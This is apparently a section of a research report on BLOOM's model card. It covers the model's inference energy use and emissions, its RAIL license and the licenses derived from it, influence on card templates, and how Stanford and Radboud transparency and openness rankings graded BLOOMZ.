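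Luccioni and colleagues also monitored a copy of BLOOM running on 16 processors in Google's cloud as it answered users' requests. Over about 18 days it handled 230,768 requests and used 914 kWh, or roughly 4 watt-hours per request. They estimated its emissions at 19 kilograms a day. At that rate, a single copy would take about three and a half years to match the dynamic emissions of the final training run.

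About three-quarters of the electricity went to keeping the model in memory, whether or not anyone was using it. The energy per request therefore depends heavily on how busy the model is. Emissions also depend on where the model runs. Electricity at this Google site caused 394 grams of CO2eq per kilowatt-hour, almost seven times the French figure. Because anyone can download and run BLOOM, the card could not have reported the total emissions from the model's use. It could have included this test to help people choose where and how to run the model.

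### Why location matters, and how often developers report it

BLOOM's training used a third more electricity than OPT's (433 megawatt-hours against 324) but caused about a third of the dynamic emissions (25 tonnes against 70), mainly because OPT's electricity was about four times as carbon-intensive. The card's sentence about nuclear energy was therefore relevant, but it didn't replace an emissions figure.

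A wrong assumption about where a model was trained can distort an estimate of its footprint. In *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025) estimated the footprints of 234 models from a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. Their method gave 220 tonnes for BLOOM, against published estimates of 50 to 80. They attributed the difference to the method's assumptions about where the training took place and what electricity it used. For GPT-4, they used the average American electricity mix because its developers were in the United States. That approach is poorly suited to BLOOM, whose participants came from 38 countries.

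BigScience had disclosed the location in both the visible card and its header, but a study of hundreds of models depends on what reaches a common database. Ligozat had also worked on the BLOOM carbon study, so the team could check its result against a good figure, which isn't available for most models.

Morand and colleagues found even the basic inputs, training time and number of processors, for only 131 of the 897 notable models in the database, or 15 percent. This is indirect evidence about 2025, since the database includes older models and the count does not show how many developers published emissions. The researchers proposed a standard table with eight items. BLOOM's card already covers six of them: training time, processor type, number of processors, server configuration, type of facility and location. It has no figure for the data center's efficiency and gives processor usage only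 indirectly, as computing speed.

Hugging Face asks developers to report emissions if they can. In 2026 others were still building tools to use the reported figures. Green Web Foundation's *AI model cards in carbon.txt* describes an addition to carbon.txt, a file in which organizations list their environmental disclosures. Organizations can now link to a model card in the file, and software extracts the emissions from the card's header. The foundation uses BLOOM's card as its example. The software would retrieve 24.7 tonnes, about half of the study's total, with no indication that the figure excludes idle and embodied emissions.

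## How much have later model cards, licenses and transparency indices drawn on it?

BLOOM's license has had more traceable influence than its card. Several later licenses name it as their source and reuse its clauses, but the headings that later cards share with BLOOM's could have come from elsewhere. The indices that rank AI developers on openness have mostly graded BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM that BigScience trained further to follow instructions and that has its own card.

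### Licenses adapted from BLOOM's

After BLOOM's release, people kept asking whether they were free to share it and models made from it. They were, but the RAIL Initiative concluded that the word "RAIL" did not make this clear, especially since Meta had released models under similar licenses that allowed only research. In August 2022 the initiative introduced the name OpenRAIL for licenses that let anyone use and share a model, provided they pass on the restrictions. BigScience OpenRAIL-M (the M stands for "model") is the nearly identical successor to BLOOM's license, but it can be used for any model and also covers images and other content besides text. Stable Diffusion's license, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, was also adapted from BLOOM's.

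*CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1* was an interim license for the first models from BigCode, an open project that builds models for writing code. BigCode lists four changes from BigScience OpenRAIL-M. It rewrote the preamble, licensed the source code separately, dropped the duty to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version, and added a ban on malware.

BigCode's license repeats a mistake from item 5 of BLOOM's license, the word "disclaiming" where "disclosing" is meant. It forbids distributing code without "intelligibly disclaiming" that a model generated it, although BigCode's explanation makes clear that developers must tell their users that the code is machine-generated. The shared mistake is strong evidence that BigCode's license descends from BLOOM's. BigCode points out that Meta's licenses share only the general aim of promoting responsible use, so they should not count as descendants.

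McDuff and colleagues put the number of software and model repositories with responsible AI licenses at about 40,000 by the end of 2023. This count is an imperfect measure of developers' preferences, because anyone who fine-tunes Stable Diffusion and shares the result has to pass on its restrictions. One popular model can therefore lead to thousands of licensed copies whose makers never chose the terms. The count also includes licenses not derived from BLOOM's. Some prominent open-weight developers have since chosen standard licenses without a list of forbidden uses. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT license in January 2025, and OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0 that August.

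The card may also have had some influence through the licenses. It only recommended an updated card for derived models, but the later BigCode license that Pistilli and colleagues describe requires one.

### Did other model cards copy BLOOM's?

BLOOM's card shares several headings with Hugging Face's standard model card template. Both separate direct use, downstream use and out-of-scope use, and both have places for environmental impact, a glossary and the card's authors. These similarities alone don't show that Hugging Face modeled the template on BLOOM's card.

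The edit of 3 July 2022 complicates this. The old and new text that BigScience (2022) published side by side shows which headings were there before Hugging Face's format reached the card:

| Already in BLOOM's card | Added or moved to follow Hugging Face's format |
|---|---|
| Direct use, downstream use, out-of-scope uses, misuse | "Model Architecture and Objective" |
| Direct users, indirect users, others affected | "Compute infrastructure", split into hardware and software |
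| Risks and limitations | Lines explaining who would find a section useful, in more places |
| Environmental impact, under model details | Environmental impact, under training |
| Glossary, more information, card authors | A short introduction to what BLOOM is |

The left-hand column shows that BLOOM's card did not take its three-way division of uses from this edit, but the division may not have originated with BLOOM. Hugging Face had already surveyed many other cards, and Margaret Mitchell worked on both BLOOM's card and the company's format, so ideas could have passed between the two before either appeared in public. The right-hand column is firmer evidence, and it shows that Hugging Face influenced BLOOM.

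A later card with a heading for out-of-scope use is therefore weak evidence of BLOOM's influence, since its author may have just filled in the template. The general spread of model cards is not evidence either, because Mitchell and colleagues had proposed the format four years before BLOOM's card. Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse (2023), in *Opening up ChatGPT*, observed that scientists had widely adopted model cards while companies lagged behind. Better evidence would be a feature peculiar to BLOOM's card, such as the group called *parties prenantes* or the definitions borrowed from draft laws.

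BigScience had asked others to document models derived from BLOOM, and it published a card for BLOOMZ, its own derived model. But BLOOM's warnings did not carry over to BLOOMZ, at least by the standard of the Stanford researchers who graded it in 2023. BLOOM's card lists seven risks, while the researchers gave BLOOMZ no credit for describing its risks.

### Stanford's gradings

BLOOM did well in an earlier Stanford study. In *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) assessed ten developers of foundation models, large models that other people adapt for many purposes. They found 22 requirements for such developers in the European Parliament's draft and chose the 12 that outsiders could check from public information. The two lead authors independently gave each developer from 0 to 4 points per requirement, and the whole team settled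 the final scores.

BigScience and Hugging Face, graded together for BLOOM, were the only ones to reach 75 percent of the maximum score of 48. The news outlet Tech Brew (2023) reports that BLOOM scored 36, ahead of Google's PaLM 2 with 27, OpenAI's GPT-4 with 25 and Meta's LLaMA with 21.

Developers that released their models openly tended to score well for describing their data and computing resources, while those that kept control of their models tended to do better on deployment. OpenAI outscored BigScience on some requirements, by six points in all, so combining the better of their grades on each requirement would give 42 points. The draft also required developers to explain why they could not mitigate any remaining risks, and Bommasani and colleagues found that none of the ten had done so. BLOOM's card lists risks but does not discuss why they remain.

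A high score did not mean that BLOOM complied with European law, because the grading left out ten requirements, including some of the most substantive, and the EU had not yet settled the final text.

Four months later, researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton published *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), a broader assessment, again of ten developers. It scores each developer's leading model on 100 yes-or-no indicators, of which 32 concern what went into the model, 33 the model itself, and 35 its distribution and use. Two researchers scored every indicator using what the developer had made public by 15 September 2023, and the companies could then contest the results.

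This time the team graded BLOOMZ. It earned 21, 16 and 16 points in the three areas, for a total of 53. Only Meta's Llama 2 scored higher, with 54, and the average was 37.

BLOOMZ stood out for its data disclosures. No other model earned points for disclosing the sources of its data, how the developers selected them, who employed the people working on the data, or where those people were. BigScience had released the data and documented it at length, and a model card could at most direct readers to that work. The index also has one indicator for centralized documentation of the model and another for centralized documentation for people who build on it. BLOOMZ earned both points, but most of the other models did too, so having a model card did not explain much of its result.

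BLOOMZ scored zero on all seven indicators about risks and all five about mitigations. Some of the points it missed, there and elsewhere, concern things that BLOOM's own card covers:

| Indicator | BLOOMZ | What BLOOM's card contains |
|---|---|---|
| Description of risks | 0 | A list of seven |
| Development time | 0 | Start and end dates of training |
| Owner of the hardware | 0 | A French public supercomputer |
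| Carbon emissions | 0 | A figure in the header only |
| Documentation for responsible downstream use | 0 | Out-of-scope uses, misuse and recommendations |
| Energy use | 0 | "Forthcoming" |
| Evaluation of unintentional harm | 0 | No results |

BLOOM would have scored 58, enough for first place, if Stanford had graded it from its own card, each of the first five rows had earned a point, and nothing else had changed. That estimate is generous, because the graders might have found some of these entries too thin, and BLOOM might have lost points that BLOOMZ earned. Still, the choice to grade BLOOMZ instead of BLOOM clearly mattered.

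The index team recognized part of the problem and called it "documentation transience," meaning that what a developer writes about one model may not carry over properly to the next. They praised the carbon study of BLOOM as an excellent example, but the study did not cover the added environmental impact of turning BLOOM into BLOOMZ.

### Objections to the 2023 index

About a week after the index came out, four researchers published a long rebuttal, *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, Gyges and colleagues, 2023), on the blog of EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. They rescored BLOOMZ at 85 percent. They disclosed that they had worked on BLOOMZ or belonged to institutions that had, so their score isn't independent, but several of their arguments are good.

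They thought BLOOM was the project's flagship, and that the index had conflated it with BLOOMZ and left out much of BLOOM's documentation. They also objected that the graders overlooked facts in papers that the BLOOMZ card links to. For example, BLOOMZ lost a point for not naming the owner of its computing hardware, although its paper does. It seems harsh to treat information as undisclosed when the card links to it.

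They also argued that the index suits companies that run models as a service. By their count, more than ten indicators do not apply to a research model that people download. BigScience cannot report how many people BLOOMZ affects, for instance, because it does not track what users do with their downloaded copies. Releasing the weights and training data, which researchers need to check a developer's claims, counted for only about 3 points in 100.

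Their objection to the indicators on risk is less convincing. They wrote that a gun company does not become more transparent by handing out pamphlets about firearm injuries. This is a fair criticism of vague warnings, but BLOOM's card has many of them, and BigScience evidently thought them worth including. The comparison also fails for the indicators that require tests, because a developer that measures and publishes how often its model produces hateful text has disclosed a fact about the model that a general warning would not reveal.

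### Later editions

BLOOMZ appeared in only one edition of Stanford's index. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), 14 developers reported on themselves, and the average score rose to 58. Hugging Face took part jointly with BigCode and the software company ServiceNow, so its entry no longer covered BigScience's work.

For the December 2025 edition, the team revised the indicators and made several of them harder. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average score of 41 across 13 companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists neither BLOOM nor BLOOMZ among its models. Because the indicators changed, nobody can tell from these scores whether BLOOMZ's 53 would now be above or below average.

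The 2025 results do show how much BigScience disclosed beyond the weights. DeepSeek and Alibaba let people download their models, yet they scored 32 and 26. Open-weight developers scored higher than the others as a group, but Stanford CRFM concluded that openness does not guarantee transparency.

### Openness rankings

BLOOMZ has lasted much longer in a series of rankings from Radboud University in the Netherlands. In the first, Liesenfeld and colleagues compared 15 alternatives to ChatGPT on 13 features, such as whether the developers had released the code, training data and weights. They rated each feature as open, partly open or closed. The project behind BLOOMZ and a related model, mT0, was in the top two with Open Assistant. Model cards were not among the 13 features, so BLOOMZ's card did not count toward its ranking.

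In *Rethinking open source generative AI*, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) argued that openness comes in degrees and has many components, so it is risky to call a model open based on its license or weights alone. In their table from this period, BLOOMZ scored 12 points across 14 features, half a point less than OLMo 7B Instruct from the nonprofit institute Ai2.

The table has since become the European Open Source AI Index, which does count model cards. Its 2025 entry for BLOOMZ gives the evidence feature by feature, so one can see where the credit comes from:

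- Five features concern the release of data, weights and training code.
- Six concern documentation: of the code and the architecture, a preprint, a peer-reviewed paper, a model card and a datasheet for the training data.
- Three concern access: a software package, which does not exist; an online service, which had been paused; and the license, which the index notes "imposes some limitations".

The model card is only one of the 14 features, and that card is for BLOOMZ-P3, a variant of BLOOMZ. BLOOM's own page is included as the place to download the original weights. The license may count against the project, since the criterion is approval by the Open Source Initiative, which Attachment A rules out.

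None of this has hurt BLOOMZ's ranking much. In the list of 27 August 2026 from Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025), it was third of about 120 entries, behind the Chinese model YuLan-Mini and the Swiss model Apertus, just ahead of OLMo and far above Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. BLOOMZ can stay near the top because its data, code and papers remain open as it ages, and the ranking does not measure how well a model works. Dingemanse (2024) also used BLOOMZ to teach people what openness means, comparing it with Meta's Llama 3.1 in the index's guide to models whose developers call them open source.
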